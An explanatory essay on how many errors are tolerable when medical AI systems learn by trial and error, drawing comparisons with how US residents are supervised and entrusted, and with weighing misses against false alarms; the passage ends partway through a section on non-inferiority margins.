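# Acceptable error rates and supervision for AI systems that learn by trial and error in medicine and other high-stakes work

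## What is at stake when an AI system learns by trial and error?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards the actions that score well. This differs from supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers in advance, as when radiologists label X-rays and the system learns to reproduce their labels. In medicine, reinforcement learning suits treatments that doctors adjust repeatedly, such as insulin, blood thinners or ventilator settings, because the effect of each adjustment shows only later and nobody can write down the correct sequence beforehand. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes the method in its glossary as "essentially trial and error learning".

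When an AI system learns by trial and error, some of the actions it tries will turn out worse than what a doctor would have done. If it tries them on patients, those patients bear the consequences. How many such mistakes are acceptable, and who should supervise the system, depend a good deal on where it learns and what kind of mistakes it makes.

### Choosing an insulin dose

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients in Shanghai. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years. Too much makes it fall too low, which can cause confusion, seizures and, at worst, death within hours.

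The system divides the day into seven points, before and after each meal and at bedtime. At each point it uses the patient's glucose readings so far, laboratory results, diagnoses, other drugs and age to choose an action, which is a dose between 1 and 40 units. The score depends on the glucose reading and ranges from −1 to 1, with −1 for any reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the usual threshold for low blood glucose. The rule the system uses to choose a dose is called the policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total score.

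The system has to add up its scores over time, because a dose before breakfast still affects the reading before lunch. If the scores are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the system aims to maximize r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₃ + …, in which each reading counts a tenth less than the one before it. A dose that produces a good reading at ten o'clock and a dangerous one at noon therefore gets a low total score.

Whoever designs the score has to judge how harmful each outcome is. This score gives −1 to a glucose reading of 68 and to one of 38, although a glass of juice may correct the first and the second is an emergency. However, Wang and colleagues added a second term to the training that pulled the policy towards the doses clinicians had actually given, which kept it within a range they would recognise.

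Suppose the policy has been giving 10 units to patients of a certain kind, with fair results. A dose of 12 units might work better, or it might send some of them too low. Giving 12 units to find out is called exploration.

### Why a learner has to try uncertain actions

An AI system that is forbidden to explore on patients, and always uses the treatment that has worked best so far, can settle permanently on a worse one. This is a well-known defect of what computer scientists call a "greedy" rule. Suppose a familiar dosing regimen scores 0.5 with every patient, while a new one scores 1 with three patients in four and 0 with the rest. The new regimen is better, with an average of 0.75. The system tries each regimen once and from then on picks the one with the higher average. One time in four, the new regimen's only trial is on a patient with whom it fails. Its average is then 0 against 0.5,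 so the system never returns to it, and thousands of later patients get the worse treatment.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) works through a case with the same odds and attributes the failure to partial feedback, because the system sees only the result of the action it took. If it could see the results of both actions for each patient, choosing the action with the best results so far would work well.

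Even after a long run-in with many starting samples of each option, the greedy rule still gets stuck with substantial probability, according to proofs cited in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026). *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that the rule does succeed when the options are linked so tightly that knowing an inferior option's true average is enough to establish that it is inferior. Some dosing problems might have that structure, but a choice between two unrelated drugs would not.

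When a system learns by trial and error in medicine, some patients have to receive a treatment whose effects are uncertain. Clinical trials have always faced this problem. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) explains that identifying the best treatment requires assigning some patients to every treatment, which limits how well the patients in the trial can fare. The usual measure of this loss is regret, the difference between the total score the best possible policy would have earned and the total the learner earned.

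An AI system that learns efficiently may, unless designed otherwise, concentrate its mistakes on the patients who lose least from each experiment. Its total regret, the benefit lost by not always choosing the best treatment, doesn't show how that loss is divided among patients. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) describes a simple case in which two groups of patients share one treatment of uncertain value, and each group has a better one of its own. Suppose the uncertain treatment scores 0.5, group A's alternative 0.6 and group B's 0.8. Each test of the uncertain treatment then adds 0.1 to total regret if done in group A and 0.3 if done in group B. The policy with the least total regret runs all the tests on group A, and group B benefits from the results without bearing any of the burden. Baek and Farias prove that policies which minimise total regret behave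 this way under broad conditions. They also construct policies that share the burden, and test them on real data for the blood thinner warfarin, for which the right dose varies up to tenfold between patients and a wrong one can do severe harm. Sharing the burden raised total regret only slightly.

### Where the learning takes place

A system need not experiment on patients if it can learn by trial and error elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. It learned entirely in simulation, where a crash harms no one, and then raced without learning any further. Medicine has simulators too, and in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) a program practises insulin dosing on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes over 2,000 episodes.

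In offline learning, the system learns only from records of past decisions, without acting on any patient, real or simulated. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a dosing policy learned this way from the records of 5,228 patients. The appeal of offline learning, according to *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), is that researchers avoid experimenting on patients in real time.

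Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used the records of 12,981 patients, covering 119,941 days of treatment, to build a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond, and then trained the dosing policy by trial and error on that model. On patients the model had not seen, its glucose predictions were off by about 38 mg/dL on average. After this training, the system was tested on the ward in a trial with 16 patients, whose doctors could reject any dose. Average glucose fell from about 200 to about 155 mg/dL over the treatment period, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the system. But the policy had already done its experimenting on the model before it was used on these patients. Many systems have not reached a trial with patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety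 of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists a study of one such system, for dosing a sedative in intensive care, which its developers assessed only on past records.

An online learning system, by contrast, learns from the results of its own actions while it is in use. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, Oralytics, which decided twice a day whether to send each of 79 dental patients a message encouraging them to brush their teeth. It scored the results using data from a sensor in the toothbrush. Every Sunday, it used all the patients' data to re-estimate how much a message would help in a given situation. The higher the estimated chance of a benefit, the more likely it was to send a message, so while it had little evidence it kept trying both sending and not sending.

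The trial was supervised through its set-up: a university ethics board had approved the protocol, the researchers had registered it in advance, and monitoring software switched to preset fallbacks when something broke. Nobody approved individual messages. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes two more such trials: HeartSteps, which encourages physical activity, and MiWaves, which aims to reduce cannabis use. In all three, an unhelpful action means an unwanted message or a missed useful one. A badly chosen insulin dose does much more harm, so a doctor who checks every dose is a natural part of any arrangement for learning on live cases.

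There is a serious argument for accepting some of that risk. Gazi and colleagues point out that new patients differ from those in the records, and that treatments and technology change within a few years, so a policy that fitted the old data may fit the new patients poorly. Learning during use could correct the mismatch, and could in principle continue for as long as the product is on the market, without a trial protocol or an end date.

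Regulators have mostly not let medical devices keep learning while in use. A locked model does not change in use, so it stays the version that passed the tests. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning that the FDA had authorised by June 2026, and reports that such devices are generally locked once on the market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. China does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* finds that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions.

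Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, follow a similar pattern. Their developers use reinforcement learning heavily, but mostly on training tasks such as mathematics problems, programming exercises and practice conversations, where a checking program, another model or a human rater scores the answer. They then release a fixed version and later replace it with another. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, which includes these models.

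Developers today usually train an AI system beforehand, freeze it and test the frozen version. Some systems do learn while being used on patients, but the documented cases are small trials with low stakes.

### Misses, false alarms and severity

The error rate is the share of cases in which a system's decision is wrong. On its own, it can be very misleading. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 hospital patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and two warning systems must each decide whether to raise an alarm for each patient. A system can err by raising no alarm for a patient with sepsis (a miss) or by raising one for a patient without it (a false alarm).

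| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses (of 100 patients with sepsis) | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms (of 900 patients without) | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions in all | 60 | 60 |
| Error rate | 6% | 6% |
| Harm, if a miss counts 20 and a false alarm 1 | 250 | 1,010 |

Both systems are wrong about 60 patients, but System B misses half of the sepsis cases. The last row adds severity, or how much harm an error does. The weight of 20 is arbitrary, but any weight above 1 favours System A. False alarms also do harm. They lead to needless antibiotics and blood tests, and staff who hear too many of them stop responding. Where an alarm leads straight to something dangerous, such as major surgery, a false alarm could well deserve more weight than a missed case.

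The same thing happens with real models. Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly retrained a sepsis model to test software for overseeing such updates. Two successive versions both scored 0.922 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The earlier version caught 80.9% of sepsis cases and correctly passed over 88.1% of the other patients, while the later one caught 70.2% and passed over 95.0%. Applied to the 1,000 patients above, the earlier version would make about 19 misses and 107 false alarms, and the later one about 30 misses and 45 false alarms. The later version's error rate is much lower, at 7.5% against 12.6%, but it misses about 50% more sepsis cases. The oversight software referred it for clinical review because its detection of sepsis had fallen.

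Too low a dose is like a miss and too high a dose is like a false alarm, but the size of the error matters as well as its direction. Two extra units may go unnoticed, but 20 would not.

### Errors during learning and errors afterwards

A limit on errors can apply while a system is learning or to the system that results, and meeting one limit can make it harder to meet the other. Suppose one system explores freely, errs with 10% of its first 1,000 patients, then finds a better policy and errs with 2% of the next 9,000. A second system never explores and errs with 4% of all 10,000. Under a rule that allowed at most 5% during learning and 3% afterwards, the first system would fail during learning and the second would fail afterwards. Over the whole run, the first system makes 280 errors and the second makes 400. But the first 1,000 patients suffer 100 errors under the first system instead of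 40 under the second, and they don't benefit from the later improvement.

Most published evidence concerns finished systems. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes to receive insulin doses set either by an AI system and reviewed by doctors, or by senior specialists. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the specialist group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because the trial tested a finished system, it doesn't show how much harm patients might have suffered if the system had learned on the ward.

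The usual mathematical guarantees mostly bound total regret, and Gazi and colleagues warn that an algorithm with such a guarantee may still perform very poorly early on, when data are few. They add that nobody can observe true regret in practice, because measuring it requires already knowing the best possible policy. A limit for the learning period therefore has to be based on something staff can count as it happens, such as episodes of low blood glucose, and researchers have developed learning methods that aim to stay within such limits. A locked model needs only the limit on the finished system, because it stops learning before it treats anyone. A system that keeps learning in use needs both limits for as long as it learns, since each update produces an untested policy.

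## How do doctors learn on patients without too much harm?

Medicine already has many learners who improve by treating patients. In the United States, new medical graduates spend roughly three to seven years as residents, training under senior doctors. Residents prescribe drugs, insert tubes and operate, sometimes less well than a senior doctor would. The general rules for their training specify who must supervise them but set no limit on how often this may happen. Senior doctors supervise residents less closely as they come to trust them.

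### The path to independent practice

A doctor's training starts with a degree from an accredited medical school. Most students also take the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination, usually the first two parts before graduating and the third during residency. All three parts are computer-based, so a candidate can pass without an examiner ever seeing them treat a patient. After medical school, doctors enter a residency programme accredited by the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME).

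State medical boards issue licences, and most states require only one to three years of residency, so a resident can be fully licensed while supervisors still check their work. The licence covers all of medicine, so a psychiatrist may legally remove a gallbladder. Hospitals prevent this by granting privileges, which list the procedures each doctor may do there. They usually look for board certification, a specialty qualification that is legally voluntary and requires a completed residency and further exams.

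The checks continue after that, though more loosely. Hospitals review a newly appointed doctor's first cases and renew privileges every two or three years. Before granting or renewing privileges, a hospital must consult the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Specialty boards ask for continuing education and periodic assessments. State boards can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a doctor they find dangerous, generally after a complaint.

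In the Netherlands, medical graduates register as doctors based on their degree, without a separate national licensing exam. They renew their registration every five years, mostly by showing that they have worked enough hours. Dutch law also limits licensed doctors to what they are competent to do, and ten Cate (2022), in *How can Entrustable Professional Activities serve the quality of health care provision*, thinks this principle probably holds in many other countries. It is difficult to establish what a given doctor is competent to do, and when.

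### Levels of supervision

The rules now in force for US residency programmes define three levels of supervision (ACGME, 2026). Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is in the room for the key parts of the encounter or, where the specialty allows it, watches live over a remote link. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor isn't watching but is immediately available to advise or to come and supervise directly. Under oversight, the loosest level, the senior doctor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback.

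First-year residents have to start under direct supervision. After that, the level of supervision depends on the resident's training and ability and on how severe or complex the patient's condition is, so the same resident may work alone with one patient and under close supervision with the next. A committee of at least three faculty members reviews each resident's evaluations at least twice a year and advises the programme director. The director decides on promotion and, at the end of training, must verify that the resident is ready to practise independently. An attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient, remains responsible for the care throughout, and residents must tell patients their role in it.

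These levels describe how closely to watch a resident, but a resident may need close watching for one task and none for another. In 2005 ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed dividing a doctor's work into entrustable professional activities. These are tasks, such as giving a vaccine or stabilising an acutely ill patient, that supervisors can hand over one at a time once a learner has shown enough competence. For each task the learner has one of five permissions:

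1. to be present and observe;
2. to do the task under direct supervision;
3. to do it under indirect supervision;
4. to do it unsupervised, or with oversight only;
5. to supervise others doing it.

Entrustment is a supervisor's decision to let a learner do a task at one of these levels. An attending who leaves the room makes this decision only for the patient in that room. A formal entrustment decision also covers future patients. Ten Cate compares it to a small licence for a single task, and therefore wants a committee to make it based on many observations by several people.

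Dutch specialties have about 15 core tasks each, and a doctor need not reach the same level in all of them. To illustrate, ten Cate invents a physician who is certified in a specialty without ever reaching level 4 in one core task. This physician may do that task only in a team with a fully qualified colleague. A decade later, the physician has stopped doing two other tasks and would need close supervision to resume them.

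### Learning to place a central line

A central line is a thin tube that a doctor threads into a large vein, often in the neck, to give drugs that would damage smaller veins. The needle used to insert it can hit a nearby artery or puncture a lung, and poor sterile technique can cause a bloodstream infection.

A first-year resident might begin by watching others insert several central lines and practising on a mannequin. With the first real patient, the supervisor stands at the bedside, follows the needle on the ultrasound screen and takes over if the resident is struggling. After this has gone well several times, the supervisor waits down the corridor while the resident works. The supervisor would return to the bedside for a patient whose blood doesn't clot properly, since a slip would do more harm.

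The programme's committee eventually reviews the resident's whole record of supervisors' observations, complications and number of lines placed. It may then let the resident place lines with review only afterwards, and the resident can start teaching the next first-year. After graduation, a new employer has to grant the doctor a privilege for central lines and will probably review the first few.

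This arrangement can protect patients even while the resident is still making many mistakes. Suppose a new resident misdirects the needle in 10% of attempts and the supervisor stops four out of five of these errors, so that patients suffer the error in 2% of attempts. If the supervisor leaves when the resident's own error rate is still 5%, patients are worse off than they were with the supervised beginner, even though the resident now makes half as many errors. To keep the risk at 2%, the supervisor would have to stay until the resident's own rate had fallen to 2%.

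### What happens to patients when new residents start

Every July in US teaching hospitals, the most experienced residents leave, new graduates arrive and everyone in between moves up a year. If inexperience harms patients, the harm should show up then. *July Effect* (Young, Ranji and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 39 studies of these changeovers. The results varied, but the better studies, which adjusted for how ill the patients were and had a comparison group over the same period, found 8% more deaths on average, according to a team member's account in The Health Care Blog (2011). The absolute increase is modest. If 300 of every 10,000 patients die in an ordinary month, 324 would die in July.

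Other reviewers have found less evidence of a July effect. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* covers 19 studies of the July changeover, mostly in surgery, and 14 of them found no difference. One of the others found a higher death rate in July that fell steadily over the year. Counting studies like this can mislead because a small study will usually miss a small increase. Even large studies can be inconclusive. For patients with bleeding from the stomach or upper gut, *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* puts the odds of death in July at 1.10 times those in other months, with an uncertainty range of 0.86 to 1.40. That range is compatible with no effect, but also with the increase found in the better studies that Young and colleagues reviewed.

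The effects of new doctors may be easier to detect in delays than in deaths. *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients* compares teaching and non-teaching hospitals before and after new doctors start in July. Deaths did not rise in the teaching hospitals, but patients there stayed longer from July, and the difference shrank over the following months. This is roughly what one would expect if new doctors were slower and their supervisors caught the dangerous mistakes.

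Harm to patients can also peak later than July. *A Nationwide Study of the “July Effect” Concerning Postpartum Hemorrhage* reports that the odds of heavy bleeding after childbirth were higher in the first half of the academic year than in the second, and highest from October to December. One suggested explanation is that residents have more autonomy and less supervision by then. Nobody has tested this, but it is consistent with the central line calculation, in which the risk to patients can rise when the supervisor leaves too early.

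All these studies measure residents and their supervisors together, and supervisors may well watch more closely in July, so the studies can't show how often new residents err before someone steps in. Some errors do get past the supervisor. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* reports medication errors during surgery in about 0.1% of cases at one hospital. Supervised residents and interns had a markedly higher risk than attendings, although most of the errors were mild to moderate and none did permanent harm. Reporting could explain part of the gap, since a supervised case has a second doctor present who can notice the error.

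### Closer supervision and longer shifts

In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) tested whether more supervision would catch more errors on the general medical service of a large teaching hospital. Over nine months, 22 attending physicians each worked in two ways, in random order. They either joined the residents' rounds on patients who were already in hospital, or stayed away from those rounds but were available if needed.

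The service had 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when attendings joined the rounds and 107.6 when they did not. If their presence made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. So the trial didn't show that closer supervision reduces errors, but with 1,259 patients it couldn't rule out a useful benefit either. Both groups had supervision, so the trial can't show what would happen without any. Even with attendings on rounds, there was about one error for every 11 days of patient care.

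First-year residents also spoke less on rounds under the closer supervision, for 55 minutes with an attending present compared with 64 minutes otherwise. Among the more senior residents, 58% felt autonomous with the attending there, compared with 97% without. Finn and colleagues concluded that programmes should reconsider the balance between safety and autonomy. They did not follow the residents into later practice, so it's uncertain whether those with less autonomy learned less.

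The largest experiments on residents concern their working hours. ACGME has limited residents to 80 hours a week since 2003, and in 2011 it cut first-year residents' shifts to 16 hours. Tired doctors make mistakes, but shorter shifts mean more handoffs between doctors, and information can get lost in them. Two trials randomly assigned whole programmes to either the standard rules or flexible ones, which kept the 80-hour limit but allowed longer shifts. FIRST covered 119 surgical programmes, and iCOMPARE covered 63 internal-medicine programmes.

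Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019) compared patient deaths in iCOMPARE's flexible and standard programmes. They had set a non-inferiority margin of 1 percentage point, the most by which the flexible programmes could do worse on deaths within 30 days and still be acceptable. Mortality fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The statistical upper limit on the difference between these two reductions was 0.93 points, just inside the margin. In FIRST, 9.1% of patients in flexible programmes died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0% in standard ones.

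ACGME drew on both trials in 2017 when it let first-year residents work longer shifts again. The iCOMPARE margin of one percentage point, or ten additional deaths per 1,000 patients, is perhaps the closest that research on medical training has come to defining how much extra harm is tolerable. It was set to judge a scheduling policy across dozens of programmes, and nobody would apply it to a single resident.

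A third trial, ROSTERS, took place in children's intensive care units at six hospitals. Residents whose shifts lasted at most 16 hours slept more but made serious errors more often than those who worked 24 hours or longer. The results were worse at hospitals where each resident had a heavier workload. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements* (Lark, Airhart and colleagues, 2025) suggests that more handovers and more work packed into each shift may explain this. Other studies by the same research team link long shifts to more errors, but they rely on residents' own reports, whereas ROSTERS used independent reviewers of patients' charts. Lark and colleagues are not entirely neutral, since ACGME commissioned their review and one of them led FIRST. If they are right about workload, a resident's error rate partly reflects how many patients the hospital assigns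 to that resident.

### Operating without the attending

Surgery offers a more direct test of independence, because some hospitals record whether the attending took part in the operation. Tonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Resident Independence With Short-term Clinical Outcome in Core General Surgery Procedures*, used such records from US veterans' hospitals and found that patients had similar outcomes whether or not the resident operated independently. This suggests that attendings choose fairly well which residents to leave alone and with which patients. Because they make that choice, the result doesn't show that their presence is useless.

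Large differences in skill remain among surgeons who finished training long ago. For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 practising surgeons in Michigan for a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. Other surgeons rated the videos without knowing who was operating. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications 14.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. All 20 were already operating independently, so the route to independent practice does not bring all surgeons to similar complication rates.

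### What stands in place of a permitted error rate

ACGME's general rules on evaluation and supervision include many numbers, such as the 80-hour week and the three committee members, but they don't set a rate of errors that a resident may make. Programmes rely instead on examinations, case counts and the judgement of supervisors. The rules therefore offer no figure to copy for how often an AI system may err while learning.

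The examination standards in these rules apply to programmes. Over three years, the first-time pass rate of a programme's graduates on their specialty board's annual written examination must be higher than that of the weakest 5% of programmes in the specialty, or at least 80%. In September 2026, ACGME proposed also requiring, from July 2028, that at least 90% of eligible graduates obtain certification within seven years. A pass mark allows some wrong answers on an examination, but nobody has translated these into a tolerated number of mistakes on patients.

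Specialties also set minimum numbers of procedures. CORD's *EMARC Program Coordinator Manual* (2025), a handbook for staff who run emergency-medicine residencies, lists ACGME's minimums for that specialty. The minimum for central lines has long been 20. A minimum ensures some experience, but a resident who punctures an artery in five of 20 attempts meets it as soon as one who punctures none. Some departments also use cumulative-sum charts, which track a trainee's failures at one procedure against a rate chosen in advance, but ACGME's general rules don't require them.

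Supervisors therefore rely mostly on judgement, and *Ward rounds in internal medicine* notes that there is no gold standard for how and when to entrust a task to a trainee. Supervisors do seem to recognise very strong and very weak students. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, the medical students whom supervisors trusted to work unsupervised nearly always had high ratings for skill, and those whom they didn't trust at all mostly had low ones. But about 70% of decisions fell at two middle levels, where the supervisor double-checks either all of the student's findings or only the key ones. At these levels, trust was only loosely related to skill. For example, in written documentation, 41% of the students judged to need every finding checked had ratings at or near advanced.

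Besides the learner's skill, these decisions depend on the patient, the setting, the supervisor's readiness to trust, and the relationship between supervisor and learner. According to *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, supervisors often make daily entrustment decisions implicitly, guided by what the clinical service needs. On a busy night, a resident may get more independence because nobody is free to watch.

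Still, there are good reasons not to set a numerical limit on residents' errors. A resident may do a given procedure only a few dozen times, too few to measure a low error rate precisely. Better residents tend to get harder cases, which makes their results look worse. And ACGME expects residents to report mistakes and near misses, which they would be less willing to do if each report counted towards a limit. These reasons are weaker for a hospital or a whole specialty, which could pool thousands of cases and publish how patients fare at each level of supervision.

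### Promotion by the calendar and weak discipline

Critics have long objected that residents gain independence largely by serving their time. ACGME requires programmes to increase residents' autonomy as they progress but gives little specific guidance on how, so many programmes have traditionally relied on years of experience alone, according to *Use of graded responsibility and common entrustment considerations*. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* adds that residents get widely varying amounts of autonomy during training, but all begin independent practice when they graduate. Ten Cate objects that a licence or specialty certificate covers so many tasks that no committee can have seen enough of all of them, and that some doctors receive one without meeting the expected standard.

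The current rules require residents to do more than complete a fixed term. Programmes must assess them against written milestones for their specialty, and a resident who falls behind may need a plan that extends the training. The proposed 2028 rules would also require each programme to have a written policy on how it judges that a resident is ready to work more independently and when direct supervision is compulsory. Still, several years on the wards expose a resident to rare emergencies that a quick learner on a shorter course might never see. The best arrangement might combine a minimum term with separate decisions about a resident's readiness for each important task.

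The main complaint about supervision after training is that medical boards intervene too rarely and too late. Studdert and colleagues (*Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, 2016) found that about 1% of US doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims over ten years. A payment doesn't prove that the doctor made an error, and surgeons face more claims than psychiatrists. But doctors with three paid claims were about three times as likely to incur another as doctors with one, which is hard to explain as bad luck.

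Boards can reply that taking away a person's livelihood requires strong evidence, and that hospitals can act sooner by restricting a doctor's privileges. But a restriction leaves the licence intact, so the doctor can apply to work elsewhere. The next hospital should find the restriction in the national data bank if it lasted more than 30 days and the first hospital reported it.

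## How low must an AI's error rate be, and compared with what?

The European Union's AI Act, like the US rules for residents, sets no permitted error rate. It requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the technical standards that European bodies are drafting to cover how developers measure and document accuracy, but to let them decide how much is enough. Developers often don't state the accuracy they require. In *How accurate do you want it?*, Sternini, Ravizza and Cabitza (2020) reviewed 59 papers on AI for four medical uses. The share that stated a required accuracy ranged from none, for detecting influenza outbreaks, to 29%, for breast cancer screening.

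Any limit on errors depends on whom the AI is compared with, and on how much worse one kind of error is than another.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose an AI estimates the probability p that a patient has a certain illness and must decide whether to raise an alarm. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, the expected harm is p × M without an alarm and (1 − p) × F with one. These are equal when p = F/(F + M), so the AI should raise an alarm whenever p is higher than that.

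For a sore throat, a miss is an untreated bacterial infection, which usually clears up by itself, and a false alarm means needless antibiotics. If the harm of a miss (M) is 2 and the harm of a false alarm (F) is 1, the AI should recommend treatment when the probability of a bacterial infection is above one in three. For chest pain, a miss is an untreated heart attack, and a false alarm means a needless night in hospital. If M is 200 and F is 2, the AI should raise an alarm when the probability of a heart attack is above about 1%.

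The same weights show whether an AI does less harm than current care. In the table below, clinicians and an AI each assess 1,000 patients, and they make the same number of errors whether the complaint is a sore throat or chest pain. All the figures are invented.

| | Clinicians | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 110 | 40 |
| Error rate | 11.5% | 6% |
| Harm if the complaint is a sore throat | 120 | 80 |
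| Harm if the complaint is chest pain | 1,220 | 4,080 |

The AI makes about half as many errors as the clinicians. It does a third less harm than they do for sore throats, but more than three times as much for chest pain. It misses 15 more patients and raises 70 fewer false alarms, so it does less harm only if a miss is less than about 4.7 (70/15) times as bad as a false alarm. For chest pain, an AI with 40 false alarms could miss at most five patients without doing more harm than the clinicians.

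Data alone can't settle how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because that depends on how much people mind each outcome. But often we only need to know whether the ratio is above or below a break-even figure. *Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing* describes an AI that sorts patients who arrive with eye problems. It caught 94.5% of urgent cases, compared with 96.4% for triage nurses, and correctly classed 42.4% of the other patients as non-urgent, compared with 25.1%. In a clinic where half the patients are urgent, the AI does less harm only if a miss is less than about 9 times as bad as a false alarm. Where one patient in ten is urgent, the break-even figure is about 82, because there are many more false alarms to avoid for each urgent case. If a miss is 30 times as bad, the second clinic should prefer the AI and the first should keep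 its nurses.

Sternini and colleagues propose requiring higher accuracy for more severe conditions. In the papers they reviewed, the average share of cases detected rose with severity, from 75% for psoriasis to 81% for knee osteoarthritis and 87% for breast cancer, but overall accuracy did not.

### The average clinician, the best, or the one available

A common proposal is that an AI should do at least as well as a human clinician, but clinicians differ greatly in accuracy. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, radiologists detect between 53.6% and 95.5% of abnormal chest X-rays, depending on the radiologist's experience and the disease. The same problem arises outside medicine. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that researchers long quoted a human error rate of 5.1% on a well-known photo-labelling test. A more careful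 study later found that the best human labeller had an error rate below 1% on a large subset of the categories.

Whether a product passes can depend on which clinician it is compared with. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency head scans, of which 176 showed bleeding.

| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 24 | 21 |
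| Reader 2 | 8 | 17 |
| Average of the two readers | 16 | 19 |
| Best of the three AI products | 17 | 39 |

The AI does less harm than reader 1 if missing a bleed is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems very likely. It misses more bleeds and raises more false alarms than reader 2, and does slightly worse than the average.

If an AI matches the average clinician, patients as a whole are no worse off when it takes over, but those who would have seen a better clinician get worse care. The average may also include substandard work. Negligence law compares a person's conduct with that of a "reasonable person", and *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person.

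Many specialists want AI to match the best clinicians. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, about 16% of those invited. Among respondents, 52% wanted an AI that helps dermatologists diagnose to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, but only 38% wanted this of an AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma. French cardiologists were less demanding. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 48% would accept an AI comparable to the average clinician, while 35% wanted expert level or better.

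The best clinician can't see every patient, which is a problem for this standard. If a hospital rejected the head-scan AI because reader 2 is better, some patients would get reader 1 instead. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, therefore compare the AI with the best reasonably available clinician, who in practice is often the one the AI would replace.

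Some patients can't see a clinician soon. Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, argues that the comparison should include the harm done by waiting. According to Rowe, one in seven people in the UK now turn to an AI chatbot for health advice instead of seeing their GP, a quarter of them because of waiting times. Rowe's argument is convincing for that quarter, but the others may well have been able to see a GP, so the chatbot's advice to them should be compared with what the GP would have said.

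I think the best way to test whether an AI benefits a patient is to compare it with the care that patient would otherwise get, but the answer can differ from place to place. In one study listed in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, an AI detected 70 of 76 patients with the condition, while local radiologists detected 25. The AI also raised 198 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 25. An AI like this could greatly improve care there but worsen it at a leading hospital. Where care is very poor, almost any AI would pass this test, so a health service that relied on it alone could end up giving its poorest areas the worst systems, with no pressure to improve them.

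### How much worse is still acceptable?

A trial cannot prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so researchers set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall they will accept. Suppose clinicians detect 90% of cases and the margin is 3 percentage points. In the trial, the AI detects 89%, a shortfall of 1 point. The trial also gives a range of plausible values for the true shortfall. If that range extends up to 2.5 points, the AI passes. If the trial was smaller and the range extends up to 5 points, the AI fails, even though the measured shortfall is the same.

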